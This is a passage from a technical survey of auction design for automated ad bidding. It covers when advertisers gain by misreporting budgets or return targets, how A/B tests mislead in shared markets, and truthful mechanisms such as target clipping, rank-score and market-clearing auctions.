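|---|---|---|
| X | 20 | 10 |
| Y | 10 | 20 |
| Z | 1 | 1 |

Suppose A's true budget is $12. The market has three equilibria whether A reports $12 or $8. The table shows the value A receives in each.

| Equilibrium | A reports $12 | A reports $8 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B share X | 16.9 | 13.8 |
| A wins all of X, B wins all of Y | 20 | 21 |
| A and B share Y | 24.0 | 22.4 |

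In the middle equilibrium, A gains by reporting a smaller budget. A pays the amounts B bids, so A can spend a larger budget only if B bids more. When A reports $12, B's multiplier is 1.2 and A's is 0.91, so B wins Z. When A reports $8, B's multiplier is 0.73 and A's is 1, so A wins Z. In the other two equilibria, A loses by reporting a smaller budget. Alimohammadi and colleagues note that if a market has an equilibrium in which an advertiser gains by lying, it always has another in which a larger budget brings more value.

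The agents in this example would probably not stay in the middle equilibrium because, as in the earlier two-agent markets, an early lead tends to grow. If A's multiplier rises slightly, it keeps rising until A starts to win part of Y. A might therefore never get the gain that lying offers in theory.

### Which auctions make honesty safe?

Alimohammadi and colleagues extend the result to all truthful auctions that always sell the impression, treat bidders alike and keep the same allocation if every bid doubles. None of these auctions passes the strict test when at least two advertisers have budgets or at least two have return targets. The theorem also covers randomised auctions, such as the coin-toss auction described earlier.

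In the proof, one bidder bids b and its only rival bids $1. The bidder's chance of winning, x(b), depends only on the ratio of the two bids. They show that an auction could pass only if both bidders always had the same expected payment, which for a truthful auction leaves only prices of the form p(b) = α(b + 1), with α above zero. Myerson's formula then gives

x′(b) = p′(b)/b = α/b, and therefore x(b) = α ln b + constant.

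This is below 0 for very small bids and above 1 for very large ones, so it cannot be a probability.

In first-price auctions, advertisers can also gain from false limits if agents can choose each bid separately, but not if each agent must use one multiplier for all its bids. In the second case, the equilibrium is the single highest set of multipliers that keeps every advertiser within its limits. If an advertiser raises its budget or target, the old multipliers still meet everyone's limits, so no multiplier in the new equilibrium is lower. Rivals then face prices at least as high as before, and those already at their limits cannot win more. Only the advertiser that raised its limit can gain, so an advertiser has no reason to report a limit below its true one.

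An advertiser can sometimes get around this by splitting its campaign in two. In the earlier example with two impressions, advertiser 1 values them at $0.11 and $0.90, and its rival bids $1 for the first and doesn't want the second. If advertiser 1 reports its true target, T = 1, it wins only the second impression. It could instead create one campaign for the second impression with a target close to zero, and another for the first with a target of 9.1. It would then win both for about $1.00, which is less than their total value of $1.01.

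An advertiser that also prefers to pay less has a simpler reason to lie. If nobody else wants an impression, the advertiser can report a lower target and pay less for the same value. Li and Tang argue that this incentive weakens as more advertisers compete.

Telling the truth can also be an advertiser's best choice in second-price auctions, depending on the advertisers' values. With two advertisers and tiny impressions, the impressions can be ranked from lowest to highest by the ratio of advertiser 1's value to advertiser 2's. Advertiser 1 wins every impression above a cut-off, and it has no reason to lie if raising its reported limit always lowers the cut-off. Alimohammadi and colleagues show that this holds if advertiser 2's values never fall along the ranking and the ratio rises more and more slowly. Roughly, both advertisers then want the same impressions, which suggests that lying is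 less attractive when competition is strong everywhere. They also show that if an advertiser can gain by reporting a false budget for some set of impressions, an advertiser can also gain by reporting a false target for that set.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the earlier market where an impression at point q is worth q to one advertiser and 1 − q to the other, the advertisers want different impressions, but neither gains by reporting a false limit. If the first advertiser lowers its reported target by 10%, its share of impressions falls from 50% to 42% and it loses about 11% of its value.

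### Comparing like with like

An advertiser that expects the worst after a false report should presumably expect the worst after an honest one too. In *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, Liaw and Zhu (2025) replace the strict test with two weaker ones. The risk-averse test compares the worst equilibria after honest and false reports, and the optimistic test compares the best. They consider only false targets below the true one, because a higher target could lead the agent to break the advertiser's actual limit.

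Second-price auctions pass both tests for return targets if agents can bid separately on each impression, provided that no agent bids less than its target times its value. They also pass with uniform bidding if there are two advertisers. Liaw and Zhu leave open the case of uniform bidding with more than two advertisers.

With separate bids, the proof of the risk-averse result starts from the honest equilibrium that is worst for the advertiser and constructs an equilibrium after the lie that is no better for it. If the advertiser lost an impression before, the winner now bids too high for anyone to outbid. An impression the advertiser won before goes to a rival if the advertiser's lower target no longer justifies winning it against the rival's target. The advertiser therefore wins no more than before, so its worst outcome after lying cannot be better.

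With two advertisers and uniform bidding, the proof ranks impressions by the ratio of the two advertisers' values, so advertiser 1 always wins the first k. If a lower target makes k impressions too expensive, an agent with k − 1 has no reason to raise its bid, because it couldn't afford the next one. The full proof also tracks the rival's response, and reduces k in this way until it reaches an equilibrium.

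An example for return targets from Alimohammadi and colleagues shows how the tests differ. An advertiser with a true target of 60 cents per unit of value may get a value of 40 if it reports honestly and 70 if it reports 40 cents, which fails the strict test. But with either report, the advertiser gets nothing in the worst equilibrium and 70 in the best, so it has no reason to lie if it judges reports only by their worst outcome or only by their best.

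These tests are not very informative about budgets. An agent with a budget may have to bid below its values, so Liaw and Zhu cannot rule out low bids. Whatever budget an advertiser reports, there may be an equilibrium in which it bids enormous amounts, its rivals bid nothing and it wins everything for free, and another in which a rival does this and the advertiser wins nothing. The best and worst outcomes therefore don't depend on the reported budget.

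| Auction and bidding | Limits | Strict test | Risk-averse and optimistic tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price, separate bids | Return targets | Fails | Passes both |
| Second-price, one multiplier, two advertisers | Return targets | Fails | Passes both |
| Second-price, one multiplier, more advertisers | Return targets | Fails | Open |
| Second-price | Budgets | Fails | Uninformative |
| First-price, separate bids | Either | Fails | Open |
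| First-price, one multiplier | Either | Passes | Passes both |

The last entry follows from the definitions. If the worst outcome an advertiser can get by reporting its true limits is at least as good as the best it can get by reporting false ones, the auction must also pass the two weaker tests.

### What happens when an advertiser changes its target

The tests above compare lists of possible equilibria, but an advertiser that changes its target in a running campaign starts from one particular equilibrium. Li and Tang simulated such a change in a randomly generated second-price market with five value maximisers and ten streams of impressions.

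Advertiser A lowered its target cost per sale by 5%. It was winning only part of one stream, X, which it shared with B. A's agent lowered its multiplier to meet the new target. B couldn't afford to win all of X, so it lowered its multiplier too, and so did C, which shared another stream, Y, with B. These lower bids reduced the prices that D paid elsewhere, so D raised its multiplier. B and C then paid more for impressions whose price D set, so they had to give up some of their least profitable purchases. C gave up part of Y to B, and B gave up part of X to A. D later took part of Y from B, and B took back some of X, but A still ended up with more value than before it lowered its target.

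Li and Tang also used auction data from a large ad platform, with 85,596 bidders and about 3.1 million impressions. They changed one bidder's target at a time, for sixty bidders of different sizes, and recomputed the equilibrium. Cutting the target by 2% increased the value won in at least one case, so the effect can also occur in markets built from real data.

Results also react strongly to small changes in targets, which matters more for most bidders. A quarter of the bidders gained or lost more than 15% of their value when their target changed by 4%, and the largest changes were a gain of 45% and a loss of 46%. In another test, Li and Tang randomly raised or lowered every bidder's target by 1%. Among the 4,000 largest bidders, the value won changed by more than 20% in about 3% of cases and by more than 50% in over 0.5%. The platform's revenue differed by only 0.15% between the best and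 worst runs.

According to Li and Tang, some advertisers protect themselves by creating many campaigns with nearly identical settings, so that good and bad luck average out. Platforms dislike this because the extra campaigns add load but no information, and some platforms limit the number of campaigns. Agents whose only limit is a budget avoid this particular problem because they can offset a uniform error in their predicted values by adjusting their multipliers.

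### Why experiments can mislead

A platform or an advertiser cannot reliably settle such questions with an A/B test, which applies a change to one group and compares it with another, because the groups are parts of the same market. If a platform changes the rules for half of its users, each agent still uses one multiplier for both halves, so neither half behaves as it would if the rules were the same for everyone.

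Li and Tang tested this with real bidding data. In one experiment, they boosted each bid by 5% of the advertiser's value. Applying the boost to every auction had almost no effect on revenue, but some A/B tests showed a loss of more than 1%. On the platform that supplied the data, an error of half a percentage point is enough to affect decisions.

The errors were larger when they divided advertisers instead of users. They simulated markets with 200 bidders and 400,000 auctions, and gave half the bidders new settings for the software that adjusts their multipliers. The table shows how the new settings changed revenue in three comparisons, averaged over 100 markets.

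| Comparison | True effect | Ordinary A/B test | Corrected A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +1.21% | +13.18% | +0.86% |
| Second | −0.67% | +3.12% | −0.64% |
| Third | −0.29% | +13.49% | −0.24% |

In two of the three cases, the ordinary test made a harmful change look beneficial. Agents with the new settings won auctions from the other group, which they couldn't do if everyone had the same settings. The corrected test boosts one group's bids so that each group wins a share of auctions equal to its share of advertisers. Dividing advertisers causes this problem under any auction format, since both groups compete for the same impressions. Li and Tang attribute the errors in tests that divide users more directly to second-price rules.

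### Lying to an agent that learns

Even an advertiser that wants profit and has no limits may have a reason to lie to its agent. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, study users who each report their preferences to a learning agent, which then plays a game many times on their behalf. A false report can help a user because it changes what the other agents learn to do, even though each agent already does well against what the others actually do.

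In one of their examples, two firms each choose how much to produce. The price is 1 minus total output, and each unit costs ½ to make. If both firms report this cost to their agents, each earns 1/36. If one firm reports a cost of 3/8, its agent produces more, the rival's agent learns to produce less, and the first firm earns 1/32. The false report works like a commitment to produce more. But if each firm reports the cost that is best for it given the other's report, each earns only 1/50.

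The same thing happens in second-price auctions. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) reports simulations in which two quasi-linear agents repeatedly bid for identical items, each worth 1 to the first agent and 0.5 to the second. Both agents use multiplicative weights, a standard method that gradually favours bids that have done well. The first agent wins almost every time, but pays about 0.27 on average instead of the 0.5 it would pay if the second agent bid its full value. Once the first agent always wins, the second earns nothing from any bid below the winning one, so it never learns to bid its full value.

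A user whose true value is 0.4 can exploit this. If it reports 0.4 against a rival with a value of 0.5, it always loses in the long run. If it reports 1, it almost always wins at an average price of 0.27, for a profit of about 0.13 per item.

In first-price auctions, the losing agent's bids do rise towards its value, because the winning agent keeps trying lower bids and the other can then win by bidding more. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that for a broad class of learning agents, if the bids settle into a stable pattern, the user with the higher value wins at a price close to the lower value. This is in effect a second-price auction between the users, so they have no reason to lie. With agents bidding, users can therefore gain by lying in second-price auctions but not in first-price ones, the opposite of what happens when they bid for themselves.

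This result depends on how the agents learn. Kolumbus and Nisan cite earlier work in which agents that began with a long period of random bidding did learn to bid truthfully under second-price rules. They also expect a smaller loss of revenue with many advertisers whose values vary between auctions.

### When everyone chooses a budget strategically

The market may also become less efficient if advertisers choose their reported limits to suit themselves. *Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World* (Feng, Lucier and Slivkins, 2023) studies this in first-price auctions where each agent uses one multiplier. An advertiser can report a budget, a maximum bid or both, but these limits may not fully express its preferences. For example, each extra click may be worth less to it than the last, or each extra dollar may be harder to spare.

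Suppose two profit-seeking advertisers compete for a large group of identical impressions, worth $6 in total to A and $3 to B. If both report only budgets, they share the impressions in proportion to those budgets. When A reports $1.33 and B reports 67 cents, neither can gain by reporting a different budget. A then gets two-thirds of the impressions and B gets one-third. The total value is $5, compared with $6 if A had won everything.

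Feng and colleagues prove that if no advertiser can gain by changing only its own report, liquid welfare is at least half of the best possible. They calculate liquid welfare from what advertisers are truly willing to pay, not from the limits they report. The guarantee falls to a quarter if advertisers choose their reports at random or don't know each other's preferences.

The loss is limited even when an advertiser gets much less than it should. If prices are low and its share is small, it could raise its budget and win more without increasing prices much, so it would not have settled for its current report. If prices are high, other advertisers must be paying a lot, so the impressions must be worth at least that much to them. The first case requires a small share because an advertiser that already has a large share needs a much larger budget to win more. Against a rival with a budget of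 $1, an advertiser needs a budget of $9 to win 90% of the impressions and $99 to win 99%.

The guarantees still hold if advertisers can report only budgets. If they can report only maximum bids, which are equivalent to return targets in this model, the worst-case ratio can grow in proportion to the number of advertisers. With a maximum bid but no budget, an advertiser could face a very large bill if prices turn out higher than expected.

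Feng and colleagues don't extend these results to second-price auctions, where the same reports can lead to several equilibria. Even under first-price rules, the game in which advertisers choose what to report may have several equilibria, or none unless advertisers randomise.

### How large are the gains likely to be?

Value maximisers probably gain little by lying. Li and Tang found that cases like A's were not hard to find in random and real data, but were not frequent. To plan one, an advertiser would have to know its rivals' values and limits and predict which equilibrium their agents would reach. A wrong guess can lose it a lot of value, since even a small change in the target can change the value won by 15% or more.

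Trial and error would not help much. If an advertiser lowers its target and wins 10% more value the next month, the gain may come from the lower target or from small changes in other advertisers' targets or in the platform's predictions. To separate these causes, the advertiser would have to change its target many times, and the market would also change during that time.

None of this work measures how often real advertisers misreport their limits. The numerical results come from simulations and recomputed equilibria. Li and Tang describe duplicated campaigns, but these are a response to unstable results and do not prove that advertisers are lying about their targets.

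Profit-seeking advertisers have a more dependable reason to report less than they would be willing to pay, because this directly reduces their spending. In the example with A and B, if both instead reported their full values as maximum bids and set no budgets, A would win everything for $6 and make no profit. With a budget of $1.33 against B's 67 cents, A makes a profit of $2.67.

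## Can an auction be truthful about budgets and return targets themselves?

An advertiser can sometimes gain by giving a false budget or return target to a bidding agent that is separate from the auction. A platform could instead have advertisers report their budgets and return targets to the auction itself, which would determine who wins and what each advertiser pays over the whole campaign. Such an auction is truthful about these limits if an advertiser can never gain by misreporting its budget or target.

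An auction can be truthful about budgets and return targets if the platform already knows what each impression is worth to each advertiser. A value maximiser doesn't mind paying more within its limits, so these auctions deter false reports by charging more than those limits allow, rather than by making the reports unprofitable as Myerson's payments do. The platform usually has to give up some revenue to get truthful reports, and much less is possible if values are private too.

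### Why several items are harder than one

Suppose a value maximiser gets v = $10 of value from an item and requires a ratio of value to spend of at least R = 2, or equivalently a target of T = 1/R = 0.5. It can pay at most v/R = $5, and in a second-price auction it should bid that amount. If it bids less, it could lose the item when the price is below $5, and if it bids more, it could win at a price above $5. This is the classical argument for bidding one's value, with v/R in place of v, and it holds except when there is an exact tie.

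This no longer works when the constraint applies to the total for several items. In an example from Xing and colleagues, an advertiser with R = 2 values two items at $4 and $3, and the auction sets its bids by dividing each value by the R it reports. If it reports R = 2, it bids $2 and $1.50 against rival bids of $0.50 and $2, and wins only the first item. If it reports R = 1.2, it bids $3.33 and $2.50 and wins both for a total of $2.50. The two items are worth $7 to it, or 2.8 times what it pays, so it still meets its true requirement of 2.

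In first-price auctions, exaggerating the requirement can help instead. Suppose an advertiser with a budget of $3 and R = 2 values each of two items at $4, and a rival bids 67 cents for each. If the advertiser reports honestly, it bids $2 for each item, wins the first, and can't afford the second. If it reports R = 4, it bids $1 for each and wins both. The first-price agents in the previous section would lower their multiplier to fit the budget, but this auction keeps bidding v/R for the advertiser until the money runs out.

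The problem with pooled returns disappears if the advertiser requires its return in every auction separately. *Mechanism Design for Value Maximizers* shows that GSP is then truthful for value maximisers. An advertiser that bids its cap gets the highest slot it can afford, because to move up it would have to pay a rival's bid at least as high as the cap.

In the earlier GSP example with slots of 200 and 199 clicks, the profit-seeking advertiser gained by dropping to the second slot, but a value maximiser with a cap of $10 a click stays at the top for the one extra click. This result doesn't cover target-CPA and target-ROAS products, because they set limits on a campaign's average instead of on each click.

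### An older warning about private budgets

Economists had already found that private budgets limit what truthful auctions can achieve with profit-seeking bidders. In *Multi-unit Auctions with Budget Limits*, Dobzinski, Lavi and Nisan (2008) study auctions of identical items to quasi-linear bidders who can't spend more than their budgets. They prove that if values and budgets are both private, no deterministic auction can be truthful about both and always reach a Pareto-efficient outcome, where nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. The theorem applies to auctions in which bidders never lose by taking part and the auctioneer never pays them.

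The clinching auction meets all these conditions if the budgets are public. The price rises from zero, and each bidder demands as much as its remaining budget can buy until the price reaches that bidder's value. Whenever a bidder's rivals together demand less than the remaining supply, the bidder buys ("clinches") the difference at the current price.

Suppose two advertisers, each with a budget of $1, compete for a large group of identical impressions. The whole group is worth $2 to the first advertiser and $3 to the second. If both report honestly, the first advertiser drops out when the price for the whole group reaches $2. By then it has bought 37.5% of the impressions for 50 cents, for a profit of 25 cents. If it instead reports a budget of $2, it starts clinching before its rival does and ends up with half of the impressions for 69 cents, for a profit of 31 cents. It stays within its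 true budget, although it would have exceeded that budget if its rival had dropped out first.

This kind of manipulation explains the impossibility. With two bidders, the clinching auction is the only one that meets the conditions when budgets are public. Any auction that met them with private budgets would have to produce the same outcomes, so bidders could gain by misreporting their budgets.

Goel and others extended the positive result in 2014. As Aggarwal and colleagues describe it, the 2014 version of the clinching auction allows any limit on payment that rises with the amount a bidder receives, which covers budgets, ROI constraints and both together. The auction is truthful about values and Pareto-efficient for quasi-linear bidders, but the platform has to know their limits.

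Auction designs for automated bidding often treat advertisers' values as public and their budgets and return targets as private, because platforms predict clicks and sales themselves.

### Full revenue without budgets

The first-best revenue is the most that a platform could collect if nothing were private. For value maximisers, it equals the highest possible liquid welfare. The table shows when a truthful auction can collect all of it.

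| Private | Public | First-best revenue possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Values (no budgets) | Yes |
| Values | Targets (no budgets) | Yes |
| Values and targets | Nothing (no budgets) | Not in general |
| Targets | Values and budgets | Not in general, but at least half |
| Targets and budgets | Values | Not in general, but at least half |

*The Landscape of Auto-Bidding Auctions* (Balseiro, Deng and colleagues, 2021) established the results for advertisers without budgets. If values are public, the platform can give each impression to the advertiser with the highest T × v and charge that full amount. An advertiser that reports a higher T than its true one pays too much for everything it wins and breaks its limit. If it reports a lower T, it can only lose impressions, and a value maximiser gains nothing from the lower payments.

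If targets are public and values are private, the platform can use second-price payments with a markup. Suppose two advertisers have T = 1 and their values for each impression are independently and evenly spread between $0 and $1. The platform gives the impression to the advertiser who reports the higher value and charges the winner twice the lower report. The winner's value averages 67 cents and the loser's 33 cents, so payments also average 67 cents and each advertiser exactly meets its target.

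Some impressions cost more than they are worth to the winner. If two advertisers value an impression at 70 and 60 cents, the winner pays $1.20. Each advertiser wins exactly the impressions that cost at most twice their value to it. By the ranking argument behind the 2019 theorem, no other set of impressions would bring it more value within its limit. The markup works only for value maximisers, because a quasi-linear bidder would refuse to pay $1.20 for a 70-cent impression.

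Each of these methods relies on what the platform knows. If an advertiser that pays T times its reported value can also lie about its values, it can understate them where competition is weak and spend the savings elsewhere. If the platform must ask for the target before it sets the markup, an advertiser can report whichever target gives it the best markup, then adjust its reported values to suit its true target. These examples show only why the two methods fail, but Balseiro and colleagues found that when values and targets are both private, no auction reaches the first-best revenue in general.

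They also found that no auction can achieve the first-best revenue with quasi-linear bidders, whichever of the two is private. These bidders keep any money they save, so they have a reason to understate what they can pay.

### Public budgets and private targets

Budgets give advertisers a new reason to lie about their targets. In the first section's example with 40 impressions, advertiser A accepts up to $10 a sale and has a budget of $100, while B accepts up to $5 and has a budget of $300. Under the first-best plan, A buys 10 impressions for $100 and B buys the other 30 for $150, a total of $250.

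If A reported a target just above $5, it would get almost 20 impressions for its $100 under the same plan. Reporting a looser target therefore gets A fewer sales, so A benefits from lying about its target.

*Optimal Mechanisms for Value Maximizers with Budget Constraints via Target Clipping* (2022), by some of the same researchers, solves this by limiting how loose a target the auction takes into account. It assumes that only the targets are private. According to Aggarwal and colleagues, the auction clips each target at a threshold that depends on the other advertisers' reports, then allocates efficiently as if the clipped targets were the true ones.

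In the example, the platform could treat any target above $5 from A as $5. A then gets 20 impressions for $100 whether it reports $5.01 or $10. B gets the other 20 for $100. Revenue is $200, which is $50 less than if the platform knew A's target. The 2022 paper finds the revenue-maximizing auction for all cases with one or two advertisers, but only for special cases with three or more.

*Optimal Mechanisms for a Value Maximizer* (2024) considers a single buyer whose values and return target are both private. It shows that the platform can offer everybody the same plan, with a fixed price for taking the item and a fixed subsidy for not taking it. This earns as much as any deterministic menu of plans that lets the buyer's choice reveal its target. Menus matter more for a profit-seeking buyer with a private budget. Devanur and Weinberg (2017) note that in cases studied before their paper, the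 best menu could need as many non-trivial options as there were possible budgets.

### Making false limits unaffordable

Xing and colleagues allow both the budget B and the required ratio R to be private, while the platform knows all the values. Hold the other advertisers' reports fixed, and let V(B, R) be the total value an advertiser receives if it reports B and R. The auction is truthful about limits exactly when it meets these conditions:

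- V never falls as B rises. If reporting a larger budget B′ brings more value than reporting B, the payment after reporting B′ must be more than B.
- V never rises as R rises. If reporting a lower ratio R′ brings more value than reporting R, the value received per dollar after reporting R′ must be less than R.

Each condition rules out gains from lying about one limit, and Xing and colleagues prove that together they also rule out gains from lying about both at once.

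Myerson's formula gives a single possible payment for each allocation rule. Here a payment only has to be high enough that advertisers with tighter limits can't afford it, so several payment rules may work. The platform can always use the highest one,

payment = min(V/R, B),

which takes everything that the advertiser is able to pay. If any payment rule makes an allocation truthful about limits, this one does too, because raising the payment for a report never makes that report more attractive to somebody else. Revenue is then equal to liquid welfare.

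The allocation is more constrained. Suppose an advertiser with a budget of $10 and R = 3 receives a value of $40. It pays its whole budget, since $40/3 is more than $10. An advertiser with the same budget and R = 2 must also receive exactly $40. If it received $50, it would still pay only $10, and the advertiser with R = 3 could get the same $50 of value for $10 by reporting R = 2.

Everyone with a $10 budget and a required ratio of 4 or less must therefore receive the same value. If the required ratio is above 4, the return requirement limits the payment before the budget does, so a slightly larger budget cannot bring more value. A single function that never falls as the budget rises is enough to describe how an advertiser's value depends on both limits. But the groups of advertisers that must receive equal value can have irregular shapes, which makes it hard to find the auction with the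 highest revenue.

### The rank-score auction

Xing and colleagues instead propose a simpler family of auctions. The platform chooses scoring functions f that never rise with R. An advertiser's score for an item is v × f(R), and the advertiser with the highest score provisionally wins it. The platform then checks whether the winner's budget or its return requirement is the tighter limit.

Suppose f(R) = 1/R, so the score is the cap v/R. An advertiser with R = 2 and a budget of $5 values three items at $10, $8 and $6. The highest rival score for each item is 2. The advertiser's own scores are 5, 4 and 3, so it provisionally wins all three. At R = 2 it would owe $12, which exceeds its $5 budget.

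The auction now finds the strictest ratio the advertiser could have reported and still won enough to spend its budget. It would have won the first item with a ratio of up to 5, the second with up to 4 and the third with up to 3. With a ratio of 3.6, it would have won the first two, worth $18, and spent $18/3.6 = $5, its whole budget. Because its reported ratio of 2 is looser than 3.6, the auction takes away the third item and charges $5.

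If the advertiser had reported a budget of $7, it would also have received half of the third item, but it would have paid $7. If it had reported R = 1, it would have received the same two items for the same $5.

The third item may go unsold because the auction doesn't automatically pass it to the runner-up. Xing and colleagues suggest offering unsold items again or adjusting the scoring functions to avoid this.

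The tests used synthetic data and averaged results over 50 runs. In the main tests, all advertisers' values, budgets and required ratios came from the same distributions. The auction generally collected more than 90% of the revenue of a near-optimal benchmark that ignored truthfulness. It also earned more than first-price and second-price auctions in which advertisers misreported their limits to win more. First-price revenue fell sharply when there were many items, because advertisers reported stricter ratios to buy more with their budgets.

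The 90% figure depends on choosing good scoring functions, and Xing and colleagues chose parameters that earned more revenue in each environment. When they used eight different groups of advertisers, functions that worked well for 200 items did poorly for 1,000 or 1,600, and vice versa. This is because giving most of the items to the best-paying advertisers maximizes revenue when items are scarce but leaves many unsold when they are plentiful. A real platform would therefore need a good forecast of how many impressions it will have to sell.

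### Prices that clear the market

Liu, Shen and Wang (2026), in *Mechanism Design via Market Clearing-Prices for Value Maximizers*, avoid scoring functions by treating the platform as a market. They look for prices at which every impression sells and no advertiser could buy more value within its limits. The platform gives each advertiser i a multiplier wᵢ and solves

minimise Σⱼ pⱼ − Σᵢ Bᵢ·log wᵢ

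subject to pⱼ ≥ wᵢ·vᵢⱼ and wᵢ ≤ Tᵢ.

The first term keeps prices low, while the second pushes multipliers up, more strongly for advertisers with larger budgets. At the solution, each advertiser either spends its whole budget or has a multiplier equal to its target. The price of an impression is the highest product of multiplier and value, so this is a first-price auction with uniform bidding. The platform splits tied impressions between advertisers because otherwise a small price rise could make all of them drop out at once.

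Without the constraint on wᵢ, this is the dual of the Eisenberg–Gale program, which economists have used since 1959 to find market prices for buyers with budgets.

Liu and colleagues prove that the mechanism is truthful about budgets and targets if no advertiser could afford every impression. This agrees with the earlier result by Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth for first-price auctions with one multiplier. Liu and colleagues also prove that revenue is at least half of the first-best. In the example with 40 impressions, the market price is $5, so A buys 20 for its $100, B buys the other 20, and revenue is $200 out of a possible $250.

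The loss is larger if A has a budget of $195 and accepts up to $1,000 a sale. At $5 each, A buys 39 impressions and B buys one, and revenue is $200. With full information, the platform could charge A $195 for about a fifth of one impression and sell the rest to B for $199, for a total of $394.

The loss can't exceed half because it comes only from impressions that advertisers with tight budgets buy but the first-best plan would sell to others. The other advertisers were not willing to pay more than the market price for these impressions, so the extra revenue from selling to them is at most the combined budgets of the advertisers that bought the impressions. The platform already collects those budgets in full.

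Each advertiser's agent can set its multiplier as the auctions run, so the platform doesn't need to solve the whole problem in advance. The agent divides its planned spend per auction by the average value it has won per auction so far. The result is its next multiplier, capped at its target. For example, an agent that plans to spend 10 cents per auction and has won an average of 0.02 sales per auction would bid $5 per sale, or $4 if its target were $4.

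If all agents follow this rule and values come independently from continuous distributions, their multipliers approach the market solution. Over m auctions, each advertiser's shortfall grows only slightly faster than √m. This guarantee doesn't cover outside agents that bid separately on each impression, since they may not follow the rule.

### Bidders who want both profit and a minimum return

A quasi-linear bidder may also refuse to buy unless its return is high enough, as some buyers on Google's ad exchange seem to do. Golrezaei, Lobel and Paes Leme found the auction that earns the most revenue when buyers have private values and the same publicly known return requirement. Depending on that requirement, the auction takes one of three forms: a second-price auction with the usual revenue-maximising reserve price, one with a lower reserve, or one with no reserve and a subsidy for taking part.

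For example, suppose two bidders have independent values spread evenly between $0 and $1. With the usual reserve of 50 cents, truthful bidders get an average of $1.40 of value for each dollar they spend. With a reserve of 35 cents they get about $1.60, and with no reserve they get $2. If they require more than $2, even removing the reserve is not enough, and the platform has to give some money back. When bidders have different distributions or requirements, the best auction is more complicated.

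Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Auction Design with ROI-Constrained Bidders*, consider private values and private return requirements together. They study a single item, and the bidder must meet its requirement in that one auction. They describe a bidder by its value v and its cap c = v/R. If x(v, c) is its chance of winning, a truthful auction has to charge

p(v, c) = v·x(v, c) − ∫₀ᶜ x(z, z) dz − ∫꜀ᵛ x(z, c) dz.

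The formula applies Myerson's argument twice. The first integral runs over bidders with R = 1. Their cap equals their value, and they would never want to pay more than that anyway, so the cap doesn't affect them. The second integral runs over bidders who all have the cap c but have different values. Each of them can afford what the others pay, so only their profits matter. When R = 1, v = c, so the second integral is zero and only Myerson's formula remains.

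Suppose the bidder from the start of this section, with v = $10 and a cap of $5, now wants profit. Its rival has a cap of $4, and the higher cap wins. The bidder pays $10 − $1 − $5 = $4, the same as in a second-price auction between the caps.

The formula doesn't guarantee that a payment stays within the bidder's cap, so the auction has to ensure this separately. It also has to satisfy a condition on how the chance of winning varies between bidders.

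Ties also need more care than in the classical auction. If the rival's cap is also $5 and our bidder loses the tie, our bidder could report a cap of $6, win at $5 and make a profit of $5. An ordinary quasi-linear bidder would gain nothing from this because it would pay its full value. Zhuang and colleagues solve the problem by requiring the winner to beat the usual threshold by a small amount, such as one cent, and to pay that extra cent. Winning would then cost $5.01, which our bidder can't afford.

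They use this adjustment with Myerson's revenue-maximising auction, applied to caps instead of values. As the extra amount shrinks to zero, revenue approaches the highest that any deterministic truthful auction can earn. If no bidder requires more than r̄ dollars of value per dollar spent, that limit is at least 1/r̄ of what any truthful auction could earn, including randomised ones. When r̄ is 2, for example, it is at least half.

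Randomised auctions can earn more because a bidder that can't afford the full price might still buy a chance of winning. Suppose a single buyer is known to value an item at $10, but its required return is private. The platform could offer a 40% chance of getting the item for free and charge 10 cents for each extra percentage point, so a guaranteed win costs $6. A buyer that requires twice its spend back can't pay $6, but it can buy an 80% chance, worth $8, for $4. At a fixed price of $6, it would have bought nothing. Zhuang and colleagues prove that the best price schedule has this shape when the value is public. They leave open the best schedule for a buyer whose value and required return are both private.

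### When some bidders maximise value and others profit

A platform may not know which of its advertisers want profit, although the payments that keep a bidder honest differ between the two types.

Aggarwal and colleagues describe a design by Lv and others for several ad slots, where value maximisers require their target return in every auction. If the platform knows each bidder's type, it can rank everyone by bid, then charge VCG prices to bidders who want profit and GSP prices to value maximisers.

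This fails if types are private. Suppose a value maximiser can pay at most $3 a click, its rivals bid $4 and $2, and the slots bring 200 and 199 clicks. It gets the second slot if it reports truthfully, but if it claims to be a profit maximiser and bids $5, it gets the top slot at the VCG price of $402, or $2.01 a click. For private types, Lv and others designed an auction in which a bidder's payment depends on its slot but not on its type, and proved that it achieves at least half of the best possible liquid welfare.

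In *Optimal Auction Design for Mixed Bidders* (2025), Bei, Lu and colleagues look for the auction that earns the most revenue from one item when the seller doesn't know whether each bidder maximises value or profit. With a single bidder, the best auction changes gradually from a first-price auction to Myerson's as the bidder becomes more likely to be a profit maximiser. The seller can charge a value maximiser its full value, but a profit maximiser would respond by understating its value.

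*Revenue Guarantee of Anonymous Pricing for Mixed Bidders* (Jiang and Skoulakis, 2026) studies the much simpler option of posting one price for everybody. Suppose values are spread evenly between $0 and $10 and the price is $6. A profit maximiser buys only when its value is at least $6, which is 40% of the time. A value maximiser with T = 1 buys whenever its value is at least $2, which is 80% of the time, because the average value of its purchases is then $6, equal to the price.

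At any posted price, a value maximiser therefore buys as often as some profit-seeking bidder with a different distribution of values would. Jiang and Skoulakis use this equivalence to prove that the best single price earns at least 1/e, or about 37%, of the highest possible revenue, whatever the mix of types. The result assumes that the values of bidders who are not pure value maximisers follow regular distributions, a standard condition in auction theory. Jiang and Skoulakis also describe a market of value maximisers in which no single price earns more than about 38%, so no single-price guarantee can be much higher than 1/e.

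Jiang and Skoulakis found markets of value maximisers in which a first-price auction earns less than a posted price, even though the auction uses that price as its reserve. This can't happen with profit-seeking bidders alone, because anyone who would have bought at the posted price will bid at least the reserve. Value maximisers probably differ because those who pay more in contested auctions can buy fewer impressions worth less than the reserve without missing their targets.
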